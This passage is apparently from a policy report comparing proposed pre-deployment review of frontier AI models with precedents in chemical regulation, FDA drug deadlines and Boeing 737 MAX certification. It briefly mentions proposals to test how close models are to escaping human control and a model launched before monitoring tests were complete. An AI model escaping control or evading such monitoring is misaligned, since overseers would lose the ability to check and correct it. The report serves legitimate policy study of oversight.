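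The example assumes that every review takes 30 days and that any team can test any model. Real reviews would vary in length, and a difficult case could delay several others. A specialist in biological weapons cannot easily replace one in cyberattacks, so an agency could fall behind even if it had enough staff overall.

### Money and the next Congress

Whatever default Congress chooses, fewer models would reach the deadline unreviewed if the testers had more money. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Sexton puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million a year, somewhat more than the Associated Press reported. Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million after authorising it.

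Khan thinks that even $100 million might leave CAISI short of staff. Testing a finished model costs much less than training it, so computing power is not the main constraint. CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts and build secure facilities for classified work. OpenAI proposes rules to speed up hiring, but CAISI would still pay less than the companies.

The testers would also need new methods. OpenAI would have CAISI evaluate how close a model is to escaping human control and how far AI systems are speeding up their own development, but there is no agreed way to measure either. Khan warns that legal definitions can take years too. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. She worries that if Congress overrode state laws at once and CAISI took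 years to build its tests, there would be a period with neither state rules nor a working federal review.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill to establish a framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

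Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, could veto any of these bills. To override a veto, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, doubts that supporters could get those votes without weakening the rules until they were of little use. He suggests putting money for CAISI into legislation that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. The agency could then hire reviewers and develop its tests before it faced any deadline.

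## New chemicals: when silence counted as approval

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical, and it could go ahead unless the agency acted in time. OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act would set the same default for AI models. In 2016 Congress reversed the default for chemicals, so production now has to wait for the EPA's decision. The EPA has therefore reviewed new chemicals under both rules, although Congress changed several other things at the same time.

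### Ninety days without tests

The company's notice described the chemical, its intended uses and the amount the company expected to make. The company had to include any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most notices contained no test data. Only about 15% contained health or safety data.

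Companies had good reasons not to test. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. A company also had to give the EPA whatever it found, so a bad result would make its review harder. If it instead waited for the EPA to ask for a long test, the 90-day review period would end well before the results came in.

To make a company test a chemical, the EPA had to issue a formal rule. It first had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that the company would make a lot of it and that people or the environment might be substantially exposed. It also had to find that existing data were insufficient and testing was necessary. When the EPA relied on risk rather than exposure, it needed some evidence of danger before it could demand the tests that would have provided it.

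The EPA could partly get around this problem by restricting or prohibiting production until the company supplied more data. It still had to find a possible risk or substantial exposure, but the threat of restrictions gave it some leverage. EPA officials told GAO that when they asked for tests, companies often abandoned chemicals with uncertain sales.

In place of tests, EPA reviewers mostly compared the new chemical with already tested ones that had similar molecules, and used models to predict how toxic it would be. These predictions were better for some effects than for others. In 2001, the manufacturer PPG Industries compared them with real test results for a group of polymers. The models were highly accurate on toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time on algae growth.

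The EPA believed that its cautious assumptions produced more false alarms than missed dangers, but it based this belief on limited studies and had not validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use. Structural comparison also requires a suitable related chemical, which may not exist for a truly novel molecule. The EPA therefore had the least information in the cases where a test would have been most useful.

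Even a sound prediction could go out of date. After the review, a company could make far more of the chemical than it had forecast, or sell it for other purposes, without telling the EPA. The agency could prevent this with a "significant new use rule", which requires a new notice before anyone uses the chemical in a different way, but it issued these rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

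### What the old review caught

By 2005 the EPA had taken some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, or about 11%. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, in some cases after learning that the EPA planned to impose controls. The EPA issued orders on over 1,200 chemicals, requiring workplace protections, for example, or toxicity tests once production reached a certain level. It placed about 570 under significant new use rules.

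In 1984 the EPA also imposed immediate controls on four chemicals used in metalworking fluids. It prohibited adding nitrites to these fluids because doing so creates a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

The old review was therefore more than a formality, since it found some serious faults and led companies to change their plans. Its weakness was that when the EPA let a chemical through, outsiders could not tell whether the agency had good evidence of safety or merely lacked the evidence to object.

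### The 2016 amendment

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act became law on 22 June 2016. Under the amended text in OMB.report's *Attachment A*, a company may now begin production only after the EPA has reviewed its notice and made a determination. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can proceed freely. If the EPA finds that the chemical presents such a risk, it must regulate the chemical. The agency must issue an order when it thinks a chemical may be a risk, expects substantial production and exposure, or has too little information to decide.

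U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–182* (2016) also lets the EPA order tests when it needs the results to review a notice, which removed most of the old trap. This reform is separate from the new default, since Congress could have given the agency this power while still letting companies go ahead after 90 days.

The deadline still exists, but it is weaker. The EPA has 90 days, which it can extend to 180. If it is late, it must refund the company's fee but still has to make a decision, according to JD Supra. In the terms used for AI reviews, the default when the deadline expires is now an open-ended extension.

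Congress did not require companies to submit a minimum set of test data, as Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* notes. A month after the change, National Law Review's *EPA Releases First Determinations for New Chemicals under New TSCA* (2016) reported that the first four determinations under the new law all relied on structural comparison. The EPA now had to state a conclusion, but at first it based its conclusions on the same kind of evidence as before.

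The agency did have to show more of its reasoning. The EPA (2016) reported that it had redesigned its internal assessments so it could publish a version without confidential business information. That matters because, according to GAO, about 95% of notices under the old law contained something the company claimed as confidential.

### Before and after

The figures below come mainly from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* and *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The second column covers notices the agency completed between the amendment and 1 April 2025. Federal fiscal years begin in October.

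| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| If the EPA does not decide in time | Company may start production | Company must wait |
| Allowed without restrictions | About 80% "dropped" from review | 777 of 2,267 (34%) |
| Allowed under an order | 1,729 orders for 40,151 notices (4%) | 1,001 (44%) |
| Blocked, at least until tests are done | – | 23 (1%) |
| Withdrawn | 2,082 when the EPA was about to act (5%) | 466 for any reason (21%) |
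| Average premanufacture notices a year | 617 (fiscal 2010–2015) | 179 (fiscal 2019–2024) |

The EPA used different counts before 2016, so the first column does not add up to 100%. A federal appeals court threw out nine of the 23 decisions to block a chemical.

The long averages could hide a change that began before the amendment, but there is little sign of one in the orders. In fiscal 2013–2015 the EPA received 1,883 notices and issued 98 orders, still only about 5%. By then it was using significant new use rules much more often, though such rules do little to protect people from the use the company originally planned.

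A rise from about 5% to 44% is too large to put down to accounting. But the EPA can now issue an order solely because information is missing, so some of the increase must come from chemicals that the old law would have let through despite the missing information. The increase therefore does not mean that the EPA found nine times as many dangerous chemicals.

### Why the queue grew

According to the EPA, the amendment increased its workload about fivefold, because it previously made determinations on only 20% of submissions and now had to make them on all. That assumes companies kept submitting as many chemicals. At the old rate of 617 notices a year, 20% is about 123 determinations. The recent average is 179 notices a year, so the number of required determinations has risen by less than half. A formal determination probably takes more work than it used to, but the number of determinations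 alone doesn't explain the delays.

The reform may have caused the fall in submissions. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page by the industry's main trade association, links the fall to uncertainty about how long reviews would take. Some companies may have given up on useful products, including safer replacements for old chemicals. But the sharpest drop in premanufacture notices, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal 2019, more than two years after Congress changed the default. Other causes, such as fees, may therefore have contributed.

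Delays have become normal. In 2023 GAO found that the EPA had missed 90% of its deadlines over five years, according to a trade association official cited in Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. The amendment had restarted the review of 337 pending notices. The American Chemistry Council counted 204 notices under review in January 2021 and 361 in June 2023. By July 2025 the EPA had 436 under review, though this total includes some other types of notice.

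Companies cause some of these delays. For 136 of the 427 notices pending in April 2025, the EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The EPA completed 80 reworked assessments in the preceding six months, compared with 178 initial ones. Some rework is needed because companies change their planned production during a review, which alters the results of the EPA's models.

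The other part of the explanation is a lack of money and staff. In a report for fiscal 2023, the EPA's chemical safety office said it lacked the resources to meet its legal duties, with about 310 full-time equivalent staff for all its work (summarised in National Law Review). Fees should have covered 25% of the programme's costs but brought in significantly less, according to AgencyIQ's *EPA OIG chides EPA for consistency and transparency in decisions*. Congress had thus required the agency to decide on every chemical without ensuring it had the resources to do so.

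### Pressure on the people who sign

Under the old law, a manager who wanted a quick approval could let the 90 days run out. After 2016, someone had to make a finding, which gave managers in a hurry a reason to pressure the scientists writing it.

Several EPA scientists alleged that this happened. PEER, which represents them, says in its statement *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) that they had protested against watered-down risk assessments. In September 2024 the EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that managers had retaliated against three of the five who came forward. E&E News reports in *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* that senior managers reassigned scientists or passed them over for promotion, and called them "too 'conservative'". The events took place between 2018 and 2022.

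AllSides' *EPA Watchdog Says Officials Violated Whistleblower Protections With Dissenting Scientist* (2024) describes a more serious allegation, that managers altered assessments over the scientists' objections in order to approve chemicals within a "ridiculous" 90-day deadline. The inspector general's 2024 reports do not settle this, because they covered only the retaliation and left the scientific claims for later, as Truthout explained.

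The EPA replied that the events had begun under the previous administration, whose political leaders had put intense pressure on managers and scientists to review and approve chemicals faster. It was also considering further action and training staff in scientific integrity, according to EHN's *EPA workers faced retaliation for exposing chemical safety risks*. The EPA thus conceded that the pressure existed, but its reply doesn't fully explain the retaliation, since the period under investigation ran into 2022, after those leaders had left.

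According to the EPA's statistics, in fiscal 2018 the agency allowed 16% of the chemicals whose reviews it completed onto the market without restrictions. In fiscal 2019 the figure was 66%, under the same law and the same president. By fiscal 2023 it had fallen to 14%. Pressure on reviewers could have caused the jump, but so could a different mix of chemicals or a decision to use significant new use rules instead of orders.

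The inspector general had separately audited the programme after complaints to its hotline. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) examined record-keeping, quality assurance and staff performance standards. It found that the division reviewing new chemicals "lacks assurance" that the process works as intended and protects health and the environment. The EPA accepted the recommendations but, according to Mondaq, had still not completed the corrective actions in November 2025.

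PEER also highlighted the audit's finding that the EPA completed 3,830 reviews between June 2016 and November 2022 and barred none of the chemicals from the market. But by the end of fiscal 2022, the EPA had blocked 13 chemicals at least until the company did more tests, and had refused 286 requests for exemptions from the full process. Companies had also withdrawn hundreds of notices. A count of outright bans, like a pass rate for AI models, is a poor measure of what applicants changed or abandoned.

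### The backlog in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration made faster reviews a priority. It focused first on low-volume exemptions, a 30-day route for chemicals that a company makes at up to 10,000 kilograms a year. Between February and July 2025, pending exemption requests fell from 145 to 104, while pending full notices rose from 432 to 436. The total backlog therefore looked better, even though the queue for chemicals made in larger amounts had not shrunk.

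In fiscal 2025, the EPA received 154 premanufacture notices and completed 135, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C's 2026 Forecast For U.S. Federal And International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (2026). The agency had frozen hiring and lost several senior staff, but scientists transferred in from its research office. By late May 2026, the American Chemistry Council counted 453 notices under review. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had been pending for more than a year. At the fiscal 2025 pace, the EPA would need over three years to clear all 453, even if no more arrived.

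National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog, including exemptions, at 584 in January and 571 in June. It also reports that the EPA had found only 13 products in 2026 not likely to present an unreasonable risk, and that all the other completed determinations led to orders. The administration wanted more approvals but was still restricting most of the chemicals it let through.

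The EPA's December 2024 amendments to its procedures may shorten reviews, but opponents challenged them in court. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would speed up reviews for some categories of chemical and limit the agency's ability to pause the review period, according to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). The Senate draft would also create a "stewardship authorization pathway" to let some chemicals onto the market sooner. Congress postponed these changes and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

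Two environmental groups sued over the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Whether or not the groups win, a written finding gives critics something specific to challenge, and under the old law most chemicals reached the market without one.

### How much the default explains

The clearest effect of the new default is to keep chemicals off the market while they wait in the queue. Under the old rule, the makers of the 416 overdue chemicals could have started production unless the EPA had acted against them. The EPA would no doubt have worked differently, quickly dropping the cases that worried it least, so the number of extra chemicals on the market would probably have been lower than 416. But when the EPA was overstretched, the public was exposed to chemicals it had not properly assessed, whereas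 now companies have to wait, along with anyone who would have benefited from their products.

It is much harder to tell how much the new default made reviews more rigorous. Congress also gave the EPA the power to order tests and told it to act when information was insufficient. Either change could have increased restrictions even if silence had still counted as approval. Budgets, fees, staff and administrations also changed, and companies began submitting far fewer chemicals. The default did not change during the swing from 16% to 66% and back to 14%, so other influences are clearly large.

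The figures also don't show that the public is safer. More orders could mean better protection or unnecessary caution about harmless chemicals, and the EPA does not publish a count of the dangerous ones it missed. The agency could get closer to an answer by testing random samples of the chemicals it dropped before 2016 and those it cleared afterwards. Fewer serious hazards in the second group would be good evidence that the reform as a whole worked, but would not isolate the effect of the default.

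## New drugs: what deadlines do to reviewers

Until Congress changed the law in 1962, new drugs could reach the American market by default if regulators did not object in time, as new chemicals could until 2016. In 1992 Congress introduced deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a company still cannot sell a drug until the agency approves it, however late the decision. Drug review therefore shows how a deadline affects reviewers even when missing it does not put the product on the market.

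### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

In the 1930s a liquid medicine killed 107 people after a company sold it without testing whether it was toxic. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. The agency had 60 days to reject an application if it was not satisfied that the drug was safe, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. If it did not object in that time, the drug was approved automatically.

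By 1960 the FDA had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all these applications. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) notes that a drug could reach the market without oversight if reviewers missed the deadline. Historians have described many of the companies' laboratory and animal tests as "poorly conceived and carelessly executed", but reviewers often approved the drugs anyway.

That year the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. Each of the three FDA reviewers found problems with the application, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The chemist found mistakes in the translation of the German documents. The pharmacologist thought the animal studies were a poor guide to toxicity in humans, because animals absorb thalidomide badly. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer, judged the clinical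 studies incomplete.

Kelsey thought Merrell had not shown that thalidomide was safe, though she had no proof that it was dangerous. At the end of the 60 days she asked the company for "better evidence". Calling an application incomplete restarted the 60 days, so she could keep the drug off the market as long as she kept finding gaps in the file. Merrell's representative complained about the delay, which was costing the company sales. By late 1961 it was clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application. Thousands of babies in Western Europe had been born with these defects.

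Kelsey had in effect replaced automatic approval with an extension. But this protection depended on her persistence, since a less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out without breaking any rule. It was also incomplete, because while the FDA waited for better evidence, Merrell supplied thalidomide to doctors for loosely run trials, and thousands of Americans took it.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 ended automatic approval. As Global Health NOW explains, they also let the FDA demand proof that a drug works, whereas the 1938 law had covered only safety.

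### Fees in return for faster decisions

The FDA once approved most new medicines within a few months, but it added new steps after thalidomide and other mistakes, and by 1991 the average review took 33 months. Critics complained mostly about the wait for drugs that the FDA eventually approved, rather than about refusals. A patient with a fatal disease could die while waiting for a drug that worked.

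The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the FDA, Congress, the drug industry and patient groups. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use them to hire more staff and commit to a goal of deciding 90% of applications by a target date. The FDA had 12 months for a standard drug, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997, and six months for a "priority" drug that offered a significant improvement or treated a disease with no satisfactory alternative.

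The average review time fell by 14 months between 1991 and 2001, to 19 months, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA's drug review centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, but the fees did not begin until 1992, so they cannot account for all of the growth.

No law required the FDA to meet the deadlines, but if it missed too many, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. Once a review was late, however, finishing it quickly could no longer help the agency reach its target for the year. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, therefore expected approvals to cluster just before the deadline and drop afterwards.

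### The rush before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had already studied this problem with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Their 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the findings that year. The 2012 paper covers a longer period, 1950 to 2008, and analyses the timing of approval for 1,034 new drugs.

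Carpenter and colleagues estimated how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug that was still waiting. This measure accounts for the falling number of drugs under review as time passes. They also adjusted for the FDA's staff size and which companies had applied.

The peak in approvals moved when Congress moved the deadline, which is the best evidence that the deadline caused the bunching. Under the 12-month limit, the approval rate for standard drugs was 11.7 times the study's baseline in month 12 but only 0.4 times in month 10. After Congress cut the limit to 10 months, the rate rose to 7.8 times the baseline in month 10 and fell to 3.8 times in month 12. It is unlikely that the drugs themselves became ready for approval two months earlier just when the limit changed.

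Priority drugs were most likely to be approved in month six, when the deadline fell. Approval was an estimated eight times as likely then as in month four, and nearly 12 times as likely as in month eight. The rate was still high in month seven, so it did not drop sharply as soon as the deadline passed.

### Are the rushed drugs less safe?

Bunching of approvals just before a deadline would be harmless if reviewers had finished their work and were only waiting to sign. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before their deadline with those approved earlier or later. They looked for signs that the FDA or the company had needed to correct a mistake, including a new black-box warning (the most prominent safety warning on an American drug label) and withdrawal of the drug for safety reasons.

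The table gives the odds of each event for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to other drugs. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Event after approval | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

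If, for example, 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12% of the drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the estimate a lot, and the interval is very wide. The drugs approved just before the deadline also had significantly more safety alerts.

The comparison adjusts for the disease, the year of submission, the company's experience, whether the drug had priority, and how many drugs already treated the same disease, but it cannot adjust for everything that makes an application difficult. Reviewers may approve easy drugs early and spend the full time on drugs with worrying data, so the risk could come from the drug rather than the rush. Carpenter and colleagues partly address this by comparing the rushed drugs with drugs that the FDA approved after similarly long reviews before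 1992, when there was no such deadline. They report that this supports their result.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the paper, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer robust or statistically significant. The economists worked for the agency under criticism, but others can check a claim about data errors, so that is no reason to dismiss it. With so few withdrawals, correcting the classification of a few drugs could well make a significant result disappear.

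Another study with FDA co-authors, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), looked for signs in the review data that a drug would later cause serious problems. Drugs that had priority or already carried a boxed warning were at higher risk, but most other easily quantified information did not predict trouble. The study concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid these problems with the data they currently have, which raises doubt about whether a more careful review would have helped. It is therefore reasonable not to blame reviewers for every withdrawal. But more time might help them with things that are hard to quantify, such as an odd pattern in a few patients' records or an unconvincing answer from the company.

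Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received black-box warnings. This is evidence against a large overall decline in safety, but it does not rule out a problem confined to drugs approved near the deadline. A later study by Downing and colleagues classed 23.6% of new drugs as near-deadline approvals, according to Healio (2017), and found safety events 1.9 times as frequent among these drugs (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). If all other drugs kept their usual rate, the overall rate would rise by only about 21%, which a study of a few hundred drugs could easily miss.

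Downing and colleagues also found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Those were probably easier cases, so the result doesn't show that short reviews make drugs safer. It does suggest that a fast review is not necessarily careless. A reviewer may finish early because the evidence is clear, while one who finishes on the last day may do so because time has run out.

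Further support comes from deadlines not set by law. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most. The dates of holidays are unrelated to how dangerous a drug is, so the difficulty of the application is a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because officials choose which applications to finish before they leave.

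The bunching of approvals near deadlines is well established, and the FDA economists' stated objections concern the safety results rather than the timing. Rushed approvals probably also cause more safety problems, since two other teams found the same pattern, but the evidence is observational and the effect sizes in the 2012 paper are unreliable. A doubling of the rate, as in Downing's study, is more credible than a sevenfold increase in the odds of withdrawal.

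None of this shows that the 1992 law did more harm than good. Millions of patients may have benefited from getting useful drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net effect could be positive. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that they were not arguing for abandoning the deadlines, although other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two such mechanisms in a brief for the Cato Institute. A regulator could be required to spread its approvals more evenly over the year, or it could put some of the drugs approved in busy periods in a "holding tank" and review them again before the final go-ahead. The second option would suit AI reviews if several developers submitted models at the same time, but the second review would be of little use if the models had already been released.

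### How quality can fall while the standard stays the same

The 1992 law did not lower the standard of evidence for a new drug, but a deadline can still make a review worse by cutting short the work that comes last. This work includes writing the label, which tells doctors about the drug's risks and which patients should not take it. Late in a review, the FDA also consults its advisory committees, panels of outside experts who discuss difficult applications in public.

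In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to review and debate applications. They and the inspectors worried that the deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels and left less room for outside advice. Carpenter and colleagues found that, among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those under deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee. They found weaker evidence that drugs approved just before a deadline were even less likely to do so.

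This could explain the result for black-box warnings, because reviewers who rush the label are more likely to omit a warning that the FDA has to add later. It explains withdrawals less well. A better label might keep a dangerous drug away from the patients at greatest risk, but it would not make the drug safe enough to sell.

Managers also have reason to worry more about being late than about being wrong. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, and it may cost the agency money. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. By then the reviewer may have changed jobs, and nobody can easily prove that another month of review would have made a difference.

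When a question is still open at the deadline, the FDA can approve the drug and require the company to study the question afterwards. Suppose the trials lasted six months and reviewers wonder whether the drug damages the liver after two years. They could refuse approval until a longer trial is complete, or approve the drug and require the longer trial afterwards. The legal standard is the same either way, but if they approve the drug first, patients take it before anyone knows whether it damages the liver.

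The FDA has increasingly shifted evidence gathering to after approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. It traditionally expected at least two adequate, well-controlled trials before approval. Its faster routes often allow fewer and shorter trials, which may not measure what matters most to patients. One of these routes, accelerated approval, relies on a substitute measure such as tumour shrinkage, and the company must later confirm that patients benefit. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than one in ten new drug approvals since 1992 have used this route.

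Deferral is not always a mistake. A patient who is likely to die within a year may reasonably accept a drug with incomplete evidence, and AIDS activists campaigned for this choice. But one of them later said "We have arrived in hell", because their campaign had brought toxic drugs to market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

The value of deferring a question depends on whether anyone settles it later. Cancer drugs provide some evidence of how often that happens. The FDA gave accelerated approval to 52 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2020, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. It later converted 33 (63%) to ordinary approval, while 11 (21%) left the market and 8 (15%) still had accelerated approval.

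These figures describe what happened to the drugs rather than how many promised studies the companies completed. A company can complete a study and find no benefit, or withdraw a drug without finishing the study. The figures also cover only cancer drugs with accelerated approval, where a company has to confirm the benefit to keep its approval. A company that owes a study on a safety question may have less to lose by delaying it.

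For most of the 52 drugs, though, the later evidence did lead to a decision. But patients used the drugs in the meantime, including those that later left the market. The FDA issued new safety warnings or took other safety actions on 36 of the 52, and the median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years.

The FDA also has less leverage after approval. Before approval, it can make the company wait until a study is finished. Afterwards, the company is already earning money from the drug, and the FDA can only enforce a demand for a study by threatening to withdraw a medicine that patients may depend on.

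AI models can also be released with safety questions unanswered. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra before the UK AI Security Institute had finished its monitoring tests. A reviewer who agrees to such a launch would need a deadline for the unfinished tests and a way to restrict the model if the results are bad or never arrive.

### Drug reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA, under its commissioner Marty Makary, began the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which promised selected companies a decision in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve one of five national priorities, such as addressing a public health crisis, making drugs more affordable or moving manufacturing to the United States.

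Besides shortening the deadline, the FDA accepted parts of an application as they became ready, consulted the company more often, and had a council of experts from different fields review the drug (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). These measures could save months of waiting without reducing the time reviewers spend on the evidence, but it is hard to judge from outside whether they did.

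By March 2026 the FDA had approved four products under the programme, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). They differed greatly in how much there was to review:

- Augmentin XR is an antibiotic that dates from 2002.
- Wegovy HD is a higher dose of semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy.
- A combination of Tecvayli and Darzalex for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had cut deaths by 54% in a large late-stage trial.
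- Hernexeos is a lung cancer drug that the FDA had already approved for patients who had tried other treatments. The new approval extended it to patients who had not.

BioSpace counts all four as meeting the two-month target, but that depends on when the two months begin. The FDA accepted the application for the myeloma combination on 15 December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA’s expedited drug review activity* (2026), and approved it in March.

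A short review can leave some questions until after approval. The FDA approved a new use for Hernexeos six weeks after the company applied, based partly on an early-stage trial in which 76% of patients responded. BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner's Priority Program* (2026) explains that this was an accelerated approval, so the company still has to confirm the benefit in another study. A response rate that high may well justify giving patients the drug now, but finding out how much it helps them takes longer than six weeks.

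The FDA also refused a drug under the programme, turning down bitopertin, for a rare blood disorder, after four months. The refusal is evidence that a voucher did not guarantee approval and that the agency was willing to miss its own target in a difficult case. But Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, complained that the FDA's political leaders had made the approval decisions almost entirely themselves. Companies also struggled to learn how the agency chose drugs for the programme. If leaders select a drug because they want it on the market, reviewers may find it harder to object, even without a deadline.

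The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by the time Makary left in May 2026 and has awarded none since. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved the programme, although its parent department said the pilot was continuing.

It is too early to tell whether the approved drugs are less safe. The first approval came in December 2025, and if safety problems take as long to appear as they did in Downing's study, many will not emerge until 2030 or later. Even then, comparing these drugs with ordinary approvals will be difficult, because the FDA chose them individually and already knew some of them well.

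## The Boeing 737 MAX: when the reviewed company does the reviewing

The scientists who review new drugs may be rushed, but they work for the government. In aviation, the manufacturer's own engineers do much of the equivalent work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American airliner design, authorises company employees to check the design on its behalf. Boeing employees did most of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

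### How delegation works

Before a company can sell a new aircraft, it needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The company must show that the design complies with the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Under delegation, selected company employees make that finding for the FAA while staying on the company's payroll. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years. The FAA set up the current programme, which gives these powers to whole organisations, in 2005.

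Regulators delegate partly because the people who build a flight computer usually understand it better than any official, and partly because of the volume of work. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, to cover five Boeing programmes. Delegation also saves time, because a company that had to wait for one of those engineers at every step could face a queue like the one for new chemicals.

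The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. These counts don't reflect how important each task was, but the added tasks were not all trivial. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for a system called MCAS, and later delegated that too.

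### How MCAS changed during the review

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to make the new aircraft handle like the old ones. In certain manoeuvres, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

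Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early on, but only briefly. At a meeting in May 2012 it showed officials 482 slides, and only two lines mentioned the system, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The following year Boeing staff met to discuss how to describe it. According to an internal record quoted by Representatives DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, there might be "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. Boeing planned to tell outsiders that it was an addition to the existing speed trim system, and one of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this.

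Boeing's safety assessment covered a version of MCAS that worked only at high speed. In 2016, after flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect when the aircraft flies slowly, so Boeing let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from about 0.6.

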